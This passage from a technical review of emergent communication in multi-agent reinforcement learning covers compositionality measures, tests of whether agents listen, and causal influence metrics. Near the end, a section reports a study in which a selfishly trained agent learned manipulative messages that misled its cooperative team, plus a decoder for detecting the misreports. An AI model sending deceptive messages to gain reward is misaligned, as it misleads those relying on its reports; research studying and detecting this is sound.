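C is the set of concepts, such as "red" and "circle". For each concept c, s_c is the symbol with the highest p(c | s), so it indicates c most reliably. The score is 1 only if every concept has its own symbol, which the sender always uses for that concept and never for another.

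Topographic similarity is the most common measure of compositionality, the property of building messages out of parts that each contribute a meaning. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, compute it by taking every pair of situations and counting the attributes on which the two differ. They then count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one message into the other. Topographic similarity is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances,

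ρ = cov(R_S, R_M) / (σ(R_S) σ(R_M)),

where R_S and R_M are the ranks of the distances between situations and between messages, cov is their covariance and σ is the standard deviation.

Two colours and two shapes give four possible objects. A systematic code uses "a" for red, "b" for blue, "c" for circle and "d" for square, so a red circle is "ac", a red square "ad", a blue circle "bc" and a blue square "bd". An arbitrary code assigns the same four messages to the objects at random. For example, the circles might keep their messages while the red square becomes "bd" and the blue square "ad".

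| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Distance, systematic code | Distance, arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the systematic code, the message distances equal the object distances, so the correlation is 1. For the arbitrary code, each column has only two different values, so the raw distances give the same correlation as their ranks. Both columns average 4/3. The products of the deviations from that average sum to −2/3 and the squared deviations in each column sum to 4/3, so the correlation is −0.5.

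There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects. Eight of them score 1 and the other sixteen score −0.5, so a third of all random assignments look perfectly systematic. Four objects are far too few to establish anything about a real code.

Chaabouni and colleagues added a stricter measure, positional disentanglement, which checks whether each position in the message is informative about one attribute only:

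posdis = (1/L) Σ_j [I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j).

L is the message length, s_j is the symbol in position j, and a₁ and a₂ are the attributes about which that symbol carries the most and second-most information. H(s_j) is the entropy of the position, or how many bits it could carry given how often each symbol appears there. The measures give different results for the arbitrary code.

| Measure | Systematic code | Arbitrary code |
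|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Context independence | 1 | 0.63 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |

A receiver that had learned either code would always identify the object correctly. The arbitrary code also has more structure than its topographic similarity suggests. Its second symbol always gives the shape, and its first gives the colour once the shape is known, so "a" means red for circles and blue for squares.

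Meaning in human language often depends on context in this way. A good cook need not be a good person, so the meaning of "good cook" is not just the overlap of "good" and "cook". *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) tested seven measures on nine handwritten codes for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. Most of the measures, including topographic similarity and context independence, gave low scores to codes that combined symbols by any but the simplest rules. The exception was tree reconstruction error, which fits a vector to each concept and a rule for combining the vectors, then measures how far the result is from the actual messages. But if the rule can take any form, every code counts as compositional under this measure.

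Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, found the same problem with codes they built themselves. A perfectly regular code that joined multi-letter words end to end had a topographic similarity of only 0.63. Another code, which overlaid the words and added their letters by a fixed rule, scored 0.00, the same as random messages. A low score may therefore mean that a code has no structure, or that it has a structure the measure can't detect.

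### Four studies from 2017 to 2020

Some early papers had reported that agents rewarded only for success invent grounded, human-like words. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested this with a questioner and an answerer. The answerer saw one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The questioner could not see the object but knew which two attributes it had to report. The agents exchanged single symbols over two rounds. They trained on 80 per cent of the objects and were tested on the rest. In every version of the game, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training objects.

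| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers earlier rounds | Both attributes right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols, which would not help it describe an object it had never seen. With three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, the agents had exactly enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value, but they did not use them that way, and the meaning of an answer changed with the round. The agents developed a code that a person could write a dictionary for only when they had the smallest vocabulary and the answerer forgot the previous round. Each question then stood for one attribute, and each answer stood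 for a fixed value of the attribute being asked about.

Kottur and colleagues shrank the answerer's vocabulary and removed its memory in the same step, so we can't tell from their results how much each change contributed. The test was also small, using only about 13 of the 64 objects.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, examined the agents' internal representations as well as their symbols. They rebuilt the two-picture game of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni and ran it from 100 random starts. For every pair of test pictures, they calculated how similar the two were in the input, in the sender's representation and in the receiver's. They then correlated these three sets of similarities, much as topographic similarity does for messages. In successful runs, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other, but each correlated at only 0.33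 with the input's. In failed runs, the agents' representations stayed closer to the input. The similarity between two pictures of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

The agents were 95 per cent correct on random noise, where guessing would give 50, because they had agreed on something other than kinds of object. In a harder version of the game, the two agents saw different pictures of the same kinds of object. This should have forced them to use general concepts, yet agents trained on it were still 87 per cent correct on noise. Switching the target from one noise pattern to the other changed the sender's preferred symbol in more than 99 per cent of pairs. The symbols therefore expressed a comparison between the two inputs, unlike the English word "beaver", which applies to a beaver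 whatever is next to it.

In every human language that researchers have checked, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether messages between artificial agents follow the same pattern. A speaker received inputs from a set of 1,000, of which the most common came up 13 per cent of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. It could send up to 30 symbols, and a listener had to name the input. For runs with more than 99 per cent accuracy, the paper compared message lengths with those of the thousand most common words in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, with the shortest possible code, and with random typing.

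Nearly all the agents' messages were long, and the most frequent inputs got the longest, at the full 30 symbols. Human languages do the reverse, tending to give frequent words shorter forms, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. With the agents' alphabet of 40, including the symbol that ends a message, the shortest possible code never needs more than three symbols per message. Even random typing follows Zipf's law when the alphabet is small, because the short strings run out first. Untrained speakers behaved like random typists, which pointed to the listener as the cause of the long messages. Longer messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and they took the speaker no extra effort, as they would a human. When the researchers added a penalty for length, frequent inputs began to get shorter messages.

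Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents need a compositional code to describe new combinations of attributes, as people do when they first call something a "blue circle". The sender saw an object with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values, and the receiver had to reproduce all of them. A tenth of the combinations never appeared in training. Agents communicated these almost perfectly when the total number of combinations was large, and that number correlated with accuracy at 0.86. This makes Kottur's low scores less surprising, since there is little to stop agents from memorising 64 objects.

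How well a code handled new combinations had little to do with how compositional it was. Accuracy on new combinations correlated significantly with at least one of three measures of compositionality in only four of 141 versions of the game, about as many as chance would produce with three tests per version at the 1 per cent level. In one version, codes with more than 98 per cent accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity and from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) reached a similar conclusion using "naïve compositionality", under which a symbol's meaning never depends on the symbols around it.

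Although success on new combinations doesn't show that a code is readable, codes that score high on one measure of compositionality, positional disentanglement, usually do succeed on them. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on this measure, 90 per cent achieved more than 80 per cent accuracy on new combinations, while for topographic similarity the figure was 11 per cent. More compositional codes were also easier for new agents to learn, including agents with a different architecture.

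### How close newer codes come to human language

Most of these studies compared codes with assumptions about human language rather than with samples of it. Gilberti and colleagues measured the topographic similarity of both learned codes and real verb forms. Their sender had to convey one of 42 verb roots, one of two tenses and one of three persons in a nine-letter message from an eight-letter alphabet. They drew 50 comparable sets of verb forms from Spanish and 50 from Arabic. The eight learned codes averaged 0.25, and only one, at 0.51, fell within the range of the natural languages.

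The codes were closer to human language in which meanings they merged. In six of the eight codes, tense and person were the pair most likely to share a symbol. Human languages also merge these, as in the Spanish ending "-amos", which expresses person, number and tense. Forms like "went", which merge a root with a tense, are much rarer. The reason may be that merging tense and person adds few symbols. Two tenses and three persons take five separate symbols or six merged ones, whereas merging 42 roots with either would double or triple the number of root symbols.

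#### Translation without paired examples

The belief-matching translator in *Translating Neuralese* needed records of what people say in the situations the agents face. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) translated agents' messages into English without such records. The agents played referential games with photographs of everyday scenes, using messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64 to pick the target out of ten pictures. The translation system started as a model trained on English and was then trained further on unpaired sets of agent messages and English captions. It learned by back-translation, which translates a message into English and back, and adjusts the system until it recovers the original.

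Levy and colleagues scored the output with BLEU and the CLIP score. BLEU measures how much a text's word sequences overlap with those of a reference text, from 0 to 100. They used the best match among each picture's five human captions. The CLIP score is a vision-and-language model's rating of how well a text fits a picture.

| Text | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Translated messages, most translatable game | 9.21 | 0.19 |
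| Translated messages, least translatable game | 6.08 | 0.18 |
| Translated messages from untrained agents | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Translated Chinese captions | 5.65 | not given |
| Human captions in English | not applicable | 0.29 |

The codes clearly carry some information about the pictures, because messages from untrained agents gave almost no overlap. The codes scored higher than Chinese, but the comparison favors them, since the system had Chinese captions for only about 30,000 pictures, compared with 117,000 pictures for the agents' games. On CLIP score, the best translations cover less than a third of the distance from untrained agents to human captions. A system trained on many captions can also produce a plausible one from very little information. One translation described what was in the picture but added "and a mouse", which wasn't there.

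Messages were easiest to translate in the game whose distractors came from a variety of categories. When the distractors all came from the target's broad category, such as a cow shown with a giraffe, the messages were more varied and harder to translate. Codes from different random starts also had little in common. Within the same game, a picture whose message translated well in one code was no more likely to have a message that translated well in another.

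#### Extracting rules

Vanderplaetse and colleagues automated the more modest task of finding the parts of a message that go with a given property of the picture. Their algorithm, ASRD, groups the messages by a property, such as whether both shapes are filled in, and looks for positions where every message in the group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that never change in any group, since these can't distinguish anything.

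They tried it on drawings of two shapes in one of four spatial relations. For one set of agents, seven of the ten positions in a message were constant, so only three carried information. The symbol 12 in the first of these meant that both shapes were hollow. Three 10s meant that both were filled but different, without indicating which was which. No pattern corresponded to the spatial relation, so these agents had failed to encode a third of what defined the drawing, which a success rate would not have revealed.

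The rules were clearest on the drawings, where the agents did worst, picking the right picture only 24 to 36 per cent of the time, depending on how the networks processed the images. On photographs of people, animals and round objects, the agents were right about 95 per cent of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero and the rules tended to tie a whole message to a single value, such as "skateboarding". ASRD needs a person to list the properties in advance, and it finds only symbols that stay in fixed positions. It measures how well a code fits human categories, which is a looser test than comparing it with a human language.

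#### Whether the agents share one code

Artificial agents trained in pairs often don't understand the messages they themselves send, whereas people who share a language understand the words they use. In *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), two agents on a grid of 25 squares had to meet at the more valuable of two items, although each could see the value of only one. At every step, each could send one of four symbols. Trained partners succeeded in 98.7 per cent of episodes, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded in only 6.5 per cent. The partners had learned two one-way codes, and each agent understood only the code its partner sent. Adding a third agent to the population raised success with a copy to 94.4 per cent, and sometimes pairing agents with themselves during training raised it to 96.8 per cent.

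Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues report that their agents' codes have five features that linguists regard as hallmarks of human language, but they did not compare the codes with a human corpus. One of the five is displacement, the ability to refer to things that are absent or past. In a second game, items appeared at different moments, and the agents could exchange messages only later, when they stood on neighbouring squares. A simple statistical classifier trained on 3,500 message sequences could predict from new sequences, with better than chance accuracy, when and where an item had appeared. This shows that the messages contained information about past events. The paper calls them "time adverbials", which is a stronger claim than a classifier can support.

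*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) studied how a population of agents comes to agree on which symbols to use. Ten agents took turns as speaker and listener, and each listener also learned to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. Conventionality was the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene. On everyday photographs with one distractor, the agents succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, with a conventionality of 94 per cent. When half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, success was still 97.9 per cent, but conventionality fell to 1.6 per cent, because the listeners had learned each speaker's private code. A log pooling those speakers' messages would show little relation between symbol and scene, even though listeners understood each speaker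 almost every time.

A shared code is easier for newcomers to learn. They needed about 10,000 rounds to learn a code that had developed without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 to learn the most conventional codes. Conventionality was still about 92 per cent in a population of 1,000. In this respect the codes behave much like human vocabularies, but their meanings are less familiar. For photographs of celebrities, one symbol was associated with the combination of smiling, youth and blond hair, and another with being male, grey-haired and not young. English has separate words for these attributes, but these agents could send only one symbol at a time, so they could not combine symbols for separate attributes.

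### Correlation without use

When the receiver has no other source of information, a good score proves that it uses the messages. In richer tasks the score is ambiguous. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues switched off the message channel and tested agents in episodes where both items had high values. Agents that couldn't see each other succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those that could, since a partner's movements are informative too.

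Suppose the scout sends c whenever the target is in room 2, and a different symbol for each of the other rooms, and the hunter always goes to the correct room. In the log, the scout's symbol shares 2 bits of mutual information with the target's room and 2 bits with the hunter's choice. Lazaridou and Baroni describe instantaneous coordination, a measure of the second kind, as a test of positive listening. But if the hunter can hear the noise through the wall, it may ignore the channel completely, and the log will be the same as if it had used the symbols.

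A longer log wouldn't help tell the two hunters apart, because that takes rounds in which the target is in room 2 and the scout sends something other than c, and this scout always sends c for room 2. A less reliable scout would sometimes send another message, but whatever misled it, such as an echo, may have misled the hunter too. The log can therefore show that c and room 2 occur together, but not that the hunter went there because of c.

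## Tests that alter messages between agents trained from scratch

Two hunters can leave identical logs when one follows the scout's symbols and the other follows the noise through the wall, but replacing c with the symbol for room 4 sends only the first hunter to room 4. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, reviewed the measures then in use. Most concerned signalling, and the only one meant to measure listening, instantaneous coordination, was calculated from logs. They then found a case in which the logs are badly misleading.

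### Signalling without listening

Their agents played matrix communication games. In each round, both agents see two tables, which give each agent's reward for every combination of actions. A random draw decides who speaks first. That agent sends one symbol, the other sees it and sends one back, and then both act at the same time. The two tables differ, so the agents' interests overlap only in part. Agents with 2, 4 or 8 actions had 4, 6 or 10 symbols, respectively.

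When the payoff tables stayed the same in every round, the agents learned no code. Each settled on one action, or cycled through its actions if one agent's gain was the other's loss. When Lowe and colleagues drew random payoffs for each round, a partner's next action became harder to predict, and the messages began to look meaningful. In the two-action games, speaker consistency was 0.19, compared with 0.001 for random symbols, and context independence was 0.41, compared with 0.14. In one pair they examined closely, one agent clearly signalled what it was about to do.

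The agents did not respond to each other's messages. The researchers repeated the training but replaced each message with a random symbol before it reached the partner. Speaker consistency hardly changed, even though the messages agents sent could no longer have any effect.

| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
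| Scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Rewards barely moved either. In the two-action games the agents earned 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

The last two rows of the table suggest why an agent's symbols correlate with its actions. In the normal design, one network turns the payoffs into a set of internal features, and two output layers use those features, one to choose the action and the other to choose the symbol. Each output layer can only draw straight boundaries, so training has to separate the features of rounds that call for different actions. Because the symbol layer uses the same features, it tends to give these groups of rounds different symbols even if its weights are random. When separate networks choose the action and the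 symbol, the correlation nearly vanishes.

The accidental signal did not help the partner, though it could have. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict an agent's action from what its partner could see. The classifiers were not significantly less accurate without the message, because the payoffs already gave the same information. The pattern was the same when agents remembered the previous five rounds.

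Shared layers are common in reinforcement learning, but Lowe and colleagues claim only that signalling measures cannot rule out the failure, not that it happens often.

### Causal influence of communication

They proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC) as a direct measure of listening. For T test rounds it is

CIC = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_m Σ_a p_t(m) p_t(a | m) log₂ [p_t(a | m) / p_t(a)],

where m is a message, a is an action of the receiver, p_t(m) is the probability that the sender sends m in round t, and p_t(a | m) is the probability that the receiver then does a. The calculation goes as follows.

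1. Set up a round and fix what each agent sees and remembers.
2. Take the probability of each message from the sender's network.
3. Give the receiver every possible message in turn, changing nothing else, and record its action probabilities each time.
4. Average those probabilities, weighted by how likely each message is. The result, p_t(a), is what the receiver would do on average if the message varied at random.
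5. Measure how far the receiver's response to each message departs from that average, and take the mean over messages and rounds.

Suppose there are two equally likely messages, and the receiver takes action A 90 per cent of the time after the first and 10 per cent of the time after the second, so it takes A half the time overall. The first message gives 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.53. The second gives the same value by symmetry, so the influence, which is the average of the two, is about 0.53 bits. If the receiver takes A 70 per cent of the time after either message, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the influence is 0.

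The minimum score in the published matrix-game results is the natural logarithm of the number of messages (1.386 for four messages) rather than zero, so only the amount above that minimum is meaningful. The average score for the two-action games was 1.408. Scores were within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89 per cent of the two-action games, 98 per cent of the four-action games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-action games.

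CIC also detects listening that instantaneous coordination misses. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other plays the best reply. In half the rounds, the payoffs make A the best reply to "one" and B the best reply to "two". In the other half, these are reversed. In each round the message determines the receiver's action, but over all the rounds A and B follow each symbol equally often, so instantaneous coordination, which pools the rounds, is zero. CIC compares messages within a single round and is 1 bit.

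The influence also depends on the weights p_t(m). If the sender in the first example sends the first message 99 per cent of the time, the influence falls from 0.53 bits to 0.02, although the receiver reacts exactly as before. With a well-trained scout that always sends c when the target is in room 2, the influence would be zero in every round, however obedient the hunter. An experimenter who wants to learn how a receiver would respond to messages it seldom gets has to weight the messages equally. With equal weights, the obedient hunter scores 2 bits and the one that follows the noise scores 0.

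An average can also hide how many of the messages matter. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, count the alternative messages that would change the receiver's act. A hunter that goes to a different room for each of the four symbols scores 3 whichever one it receives. A hunter that goes to room 2 on c and to room 1 on anything else scores 3 when it receives c but only 1 when it receives a. They also altered messages during training. In some runs, the channel replaced each symbol with another, using a new mapping every episode, so a student had to learn the code from its teacher within the episode instead of memorising a fixed one. This made agents better at communicating with partners they had never met.

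#### Blank messages and swapped ones

The simplest way to alter a message is to delete it, but Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on that. Neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike those they trained on, so setting the message to zero at test time can make a receiver fail even if the messages carried no information. They recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without. This avoids unfamiliar input, but the extra network parts may themselves help agents learn, as Lazaridou and Baroni pointed out. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on rewards, measuring listening by the reward that agents gain when communication is on.

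Swapping in a real message from another situation avoids the problem with blank messages. Liu (2026) showed in *Auditability Is Not One Property* that an intervention can determine whether symbols have a causal effect, using a task designed for the purpose. Liu limits the result to that task and does not claim that the symbols have natural-language meaning.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts the same measures (signalling, listening and CIC) to latent messages between language model agents.

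### Training agents to influence and to listen

If influence marks real communication, rewarding it might produce communication. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each speaker a bonus of

c = Σ_j D_KL[p(a_j | m, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j)],

where the sum runs over the other agents, a_j is agent j's next action and s_j is what agent j sees. The first distribution is agent j's plan given the message it received, and the second is its average plan over the messages it might have received instead. The bonus is in effect CIC for one message at one moment.

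They tested it on two games in which five agents collect apples, each for its own reward. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so greedy picking depletes the orchard. One output of each agent chose its actions and learned only from the game's rewards, while another chose its symbols and could also earn the bonus. Agents with the bonus learned faster and collected more apples as a group for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the symbol output no reward for apples.

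Agents can also influence each other without a channel. In an earlier experiment without messages, one agent in Cleanup moved only when it was going for an apple, so a neighbour that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside its own view. Tests on messages need to hold such behaviour fixed. Otherwise, information that an agent got by watching another will be wrongly attributed to the channel.

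Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages must be useful, because the listener is rewarded only by the game and so will react to a symbol only if reacting increases its reward. They found that influence was rare, rising above its own mean in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps, as would be expected if listeners attend to messages selectively. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, agents that were influenced more also received more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The correlations are weaker evidence than the argument, because settings in which agents learn well may raise both influence and reward.

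Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried the same bonus and got nothing from it. Their starting point was a deadlock much like a pooling equilibrium, with a speaker that sends random symbols and a listener that ignores them. They put pressure on each side separately. The speaker minimises

L_signal = −E[λ H(m) − (H(m | x) − H_target)²],

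where x is everything the speaker has experienced so far in the episode, H(m) is the entropy of its messages overall and H(m | x) is their entropy given that experience. The first term rewards variety. The second keeps the message fairly predictable from x without forcing it to be fully determined, since pushing it all the way made training worse. The listener minimises

L_listen = −Σ_a |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|,

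where x is now the listener's experience, x′ is the same experience without the messages, π gives its action probabilities and π̄ estimates what they would be if the messages were missing. The more the messages change its behaviour, the lower the loss.

In the first task, each agent saw a handwritten digit, the speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to give the sum of the two digits. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, a finder could see which of four tunnels held treasure but couldn't reach it, while a collector could reach the treasure but saw only the area around itself. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the agents did clearly better than is possible without messages.

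| Added training pressure | Successful runs, digits | Successful runs, Treasure Hunt | Mean reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

With the influence bonus instead, none of the 50 digit runs succeeded, and in Treasure Hunt the bonus brought no significant improvement. Eccles and colleagues explain that, for any given listener, the messages that influence it most have no relation to what the speaker sees. A scout could influence an obedient hunter as much by sending it to random rooms as by sending it to the right one. The bonus probably helps only when the listener already reacts a little and can also learn to stop reacting. In the digit task, the speaker never gained any influence. A related objective did help a later system in which one agent informs another.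 In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025), agents trained without that objective took almost twice as many interactions to reach the same performance.

The listening pressure rewards any reaction to any message, and Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most such reactions are unhelpful. A high CIC in agents trained this way shows only that the training worked as intended, so they also tested the effect of a particular symbol. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, when the finder sent one of the five symbols, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75 per cent of the time. After 100 frames of each test episode, they replaced the finder's messages with repeats of the symbol that most strongly indicated one tunnel. The collector reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when it received the finder's own messages. In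 the best run, the time fell from 85 steps to 41.

The symbols evidently sent the collector where expected from the log. But the difference in time exaggerates their normal effect, because the finder's own messages change as the treasure moves, while the override indicated the same tunnel throughout.

### Listening in continuous and discrete channels

The evidence on whether a receiver pays as much attention to a learned code as to a latent message is weaker than it looks. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared messages sent as lists of continuous numbers, strings of bits, and single one-hot symbols. In their Predator-Prey task, four predators that cannot see one another hunt four prey on a 7 × 7 grid. A capture requires two predators and earns 10 points, while a solo attempt loses half a point.

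Continuous messages gave the highest return on this task, and bit strings matched them only at 32 bits, which allows about four billion different messages. With equal numbers of possible messages, single symbols did slightly better than bit strings. On another task, in which three two-legged robots carry a package, single symbols did about as well as continuous messages, while bit strings did worse, especially longer ones.

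To measure listening, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each predator's action from the messages it had received. Predictions were most accurate for continuous messages and nearly as accurate for bit strings. But the classifier used only recorded messages and actions, and nobody changed a message to see what the predator would do. Two predators near the same prey may both move towards it, and a message from one will then predict the other's move even if the other ignores the message.

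The design makes this problem worse. Each predator receives a weighted average of the other predators' messages, and the weights depend on what both the receiver and the senders see. The average can therefore reveal part of the receiver's own observation, which helps the classifier predict the receiver's action even if the receiver ignores the messages. Each predator also receives the weights themselves as real numbers, so even the agents with discrete messages had a small continuous channel. When Li and colleagues removed that channel by making all the weights equal, returns fell much more for discrete messages than for continuous ones. They suggest that continuous messages can make up for the missing weights and discrete ones can't, but the loss of the continuous channel could also explain the result.

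In one test, Li and colleagues replaced one predator's 4-bit messages with random ones, or with messages chosen by a person, who compared the predator's view with a map of which messages had accompanied which views in the past. Return was lowest with random messages, higher with the person's choices, and highest with the predator's own messages. Although the person's score comes from only 20 episodes, the test is good evidence that the other predators used the 4-bit messages and that an outsider could partly learn the code. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with continuous messages, so it doesn't show how the formats compare.

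### Pictures of a belief

CIC measures changes in the listener's actions, but Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, object that a message can change a belief without immediately affecting behaviour, just as people seldom act at once on what they learn each day. They add that training for immediate influence may turn messages into commands. They propose instead that if the speaker is as reliable as the listener's own observations, the listener should act on a report exactly as it would if it had seen the thing itself.

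In the task, a speaker sees a whole map with a forked path and a flag at the end of one branch. The listener sees one square in each direction and has time to explore only one branch, so without messages it finds the flag half the time. The message goes first to a separate network, a world model, which learns to predict what the listener will see later in the episode. The world model outputs a stored internal belief, and the listener chooses its actions from that belief and its current view. Most designs instead feed the message straight into the network that chooses actions.

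A decoder can turn the belief into a picture. Early in training, the pictures for one symbol showed only the general look of the map. Later ones showed the right-hand corridor with the flag in it. After training, different symbols produced pictures of different parts of the route, such as the end of the left corridor or the top of the right one. These pictures provide an independent measure of belief, which the hunter's choice of room could not. The researchers also used CIC to check that the listener's actions depended on the messages.

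The pictures don't show whether the symbol is a command or a location. The world model learned from what the listener later saw, so a picture of the right-hand corridor may just forecast the listener's own route. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky accept that the learned meanings are coarse and that their task cannot distinguish "go left" from "the flag is down the left corridor". Sometimes starting the listener from the opposite side of the map would separate the two, because a command would then send it the wrong way while a location would still help. To show that the belief caused the turn, an experimenter would also have to edit the belief directly and see whether the listener turned the other way.

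### Flipping one bit at a time

Smaller alterations can test which part of a message matters. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) trained a sender that heard a sound and a receiver that had to pick the matching picture out of several. The sounds and pictures came in six kinds, each named after a shape. With 10-bit messages, the receiver was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a second pair in which both agents worked with sounds.

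Pitzer and Mihai divided the bits into those that had the same value more than 90 per cent of the time and those that varied more. Flipping the varying bits had little effect on the receiver's accuracy, particularly when it worked with pictures, but flipping the nearly constant bits reduced accuracy sharply. In messages about hearts, changing the last bit from 0 to 1 cut accuracy to about 16 per cent, roughly what guessing among six kinds would give. The same bit was also 0 in messages about the other shapes, so it could not simply mean "heart" or "not a heart". They conclude that a bit's contribution depends on the pattern of bits around it.

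Statistics on the log would have ranked the bits in nearly the opposite order. A bit that is always 0 carries no information about the shape, and the ASRD algorithm of Vanderplaetse and colleagues would discard it as a constant. The bit-flipping results don't prove the statistics wrong, because the receiver had hardly ever seen a message with a 1 in that place and may have failed for the same reason that networks fail on blank messages. Replacing the whole heart message with a real message about stars would avoid this problem, but it would not show which bits matter. A fair test of single bits requires pairs of messages that the sender uses and that differ in only one bit, and a learned code may contain few such pairs.

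Flipping the varying bits had little effect when the receiver worked with pictures, but did more harm when it worked with sounds. The sender's messages still reflected the pitch of the sound, which doesn't help a receiver choose between pictures. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the varying bits carry fine detail about the sound. If so, these bits are a case of signalling without listening, because they carry information that the picture receiver doesn't use, even though it depends on the message as a whole.

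### Strong influence with a false report

The formula for causal influence of communication (CIC) doesn't include the sender's belief. If the four symbols are weighted equally, a hunter that always follows the scout's message has a CIC of 2 bits whether the scout reports the right room, always names a wrong one, or picks a symbol at random.

Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker in their games gains nothing by lying, because its listeners would learn to ignore it, but they note that this may not hold for agents that meet only once. The argument also fails if the listeners have stopped learning. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a cooperative team that exchanged latent messages while covering a grid or planning paths. They then replaced one member with a new agent and trained only that agent,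 to maximize its own reward. It learned highly manipulative messages and significantly outperformed the cooperative team. The researchers had not programmed it to harm the others; manipulation emerged when the agents competed for limited rewards or resources.

Measuring the team's reactions would have shown only that its members were listening. To examine the messages' content, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network on the cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what each sender had observed. A researcher can apply this decoder to the selfish agent's messages and compare what they would normally imply about the sender's surroundings with what the agent really saw.

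The comparison works because the team's code was settled before the selfish agent began to depart from it. If the agents were still learning the code, a scout that started using d for every target in room 2 would be misreporting only until the hunter adapted, after which d would mean room 2.

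## Experiments that tie learned symbols to human language

A code that agents develop among themselves stays private unless training ties it to something outside the game. In their two-picture experiments, Lazaridou and colleagues did this directly by training the sender to give pictures their conventional names while it also played the game. The agents again communicated perfectly, and they now used all 100 available symbols, whereas one type of sender had earlier used only two. Because many symbols matched a label, the researchers could replace the receiver with a person, who saw the two pictures and the label. People interpret labels loosely when they have to; for example, *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* mentions that they could take "dolphin" to mean a photograph of water.

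Later researchers turned to tasks in which agents search, meet and move around. Their methods range from adding no human language to adding whole sentences.

### Rebuilding what the sender saw

The method called aeComm adds none. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained each agent to compress its own view into a message from which the view can be recovered. An image network turns the view into 128 numbers, h. An encoder turns h into a short string of discrete symbols, a decoder turns the string back into 128 numbers, ĥ, and training minimises

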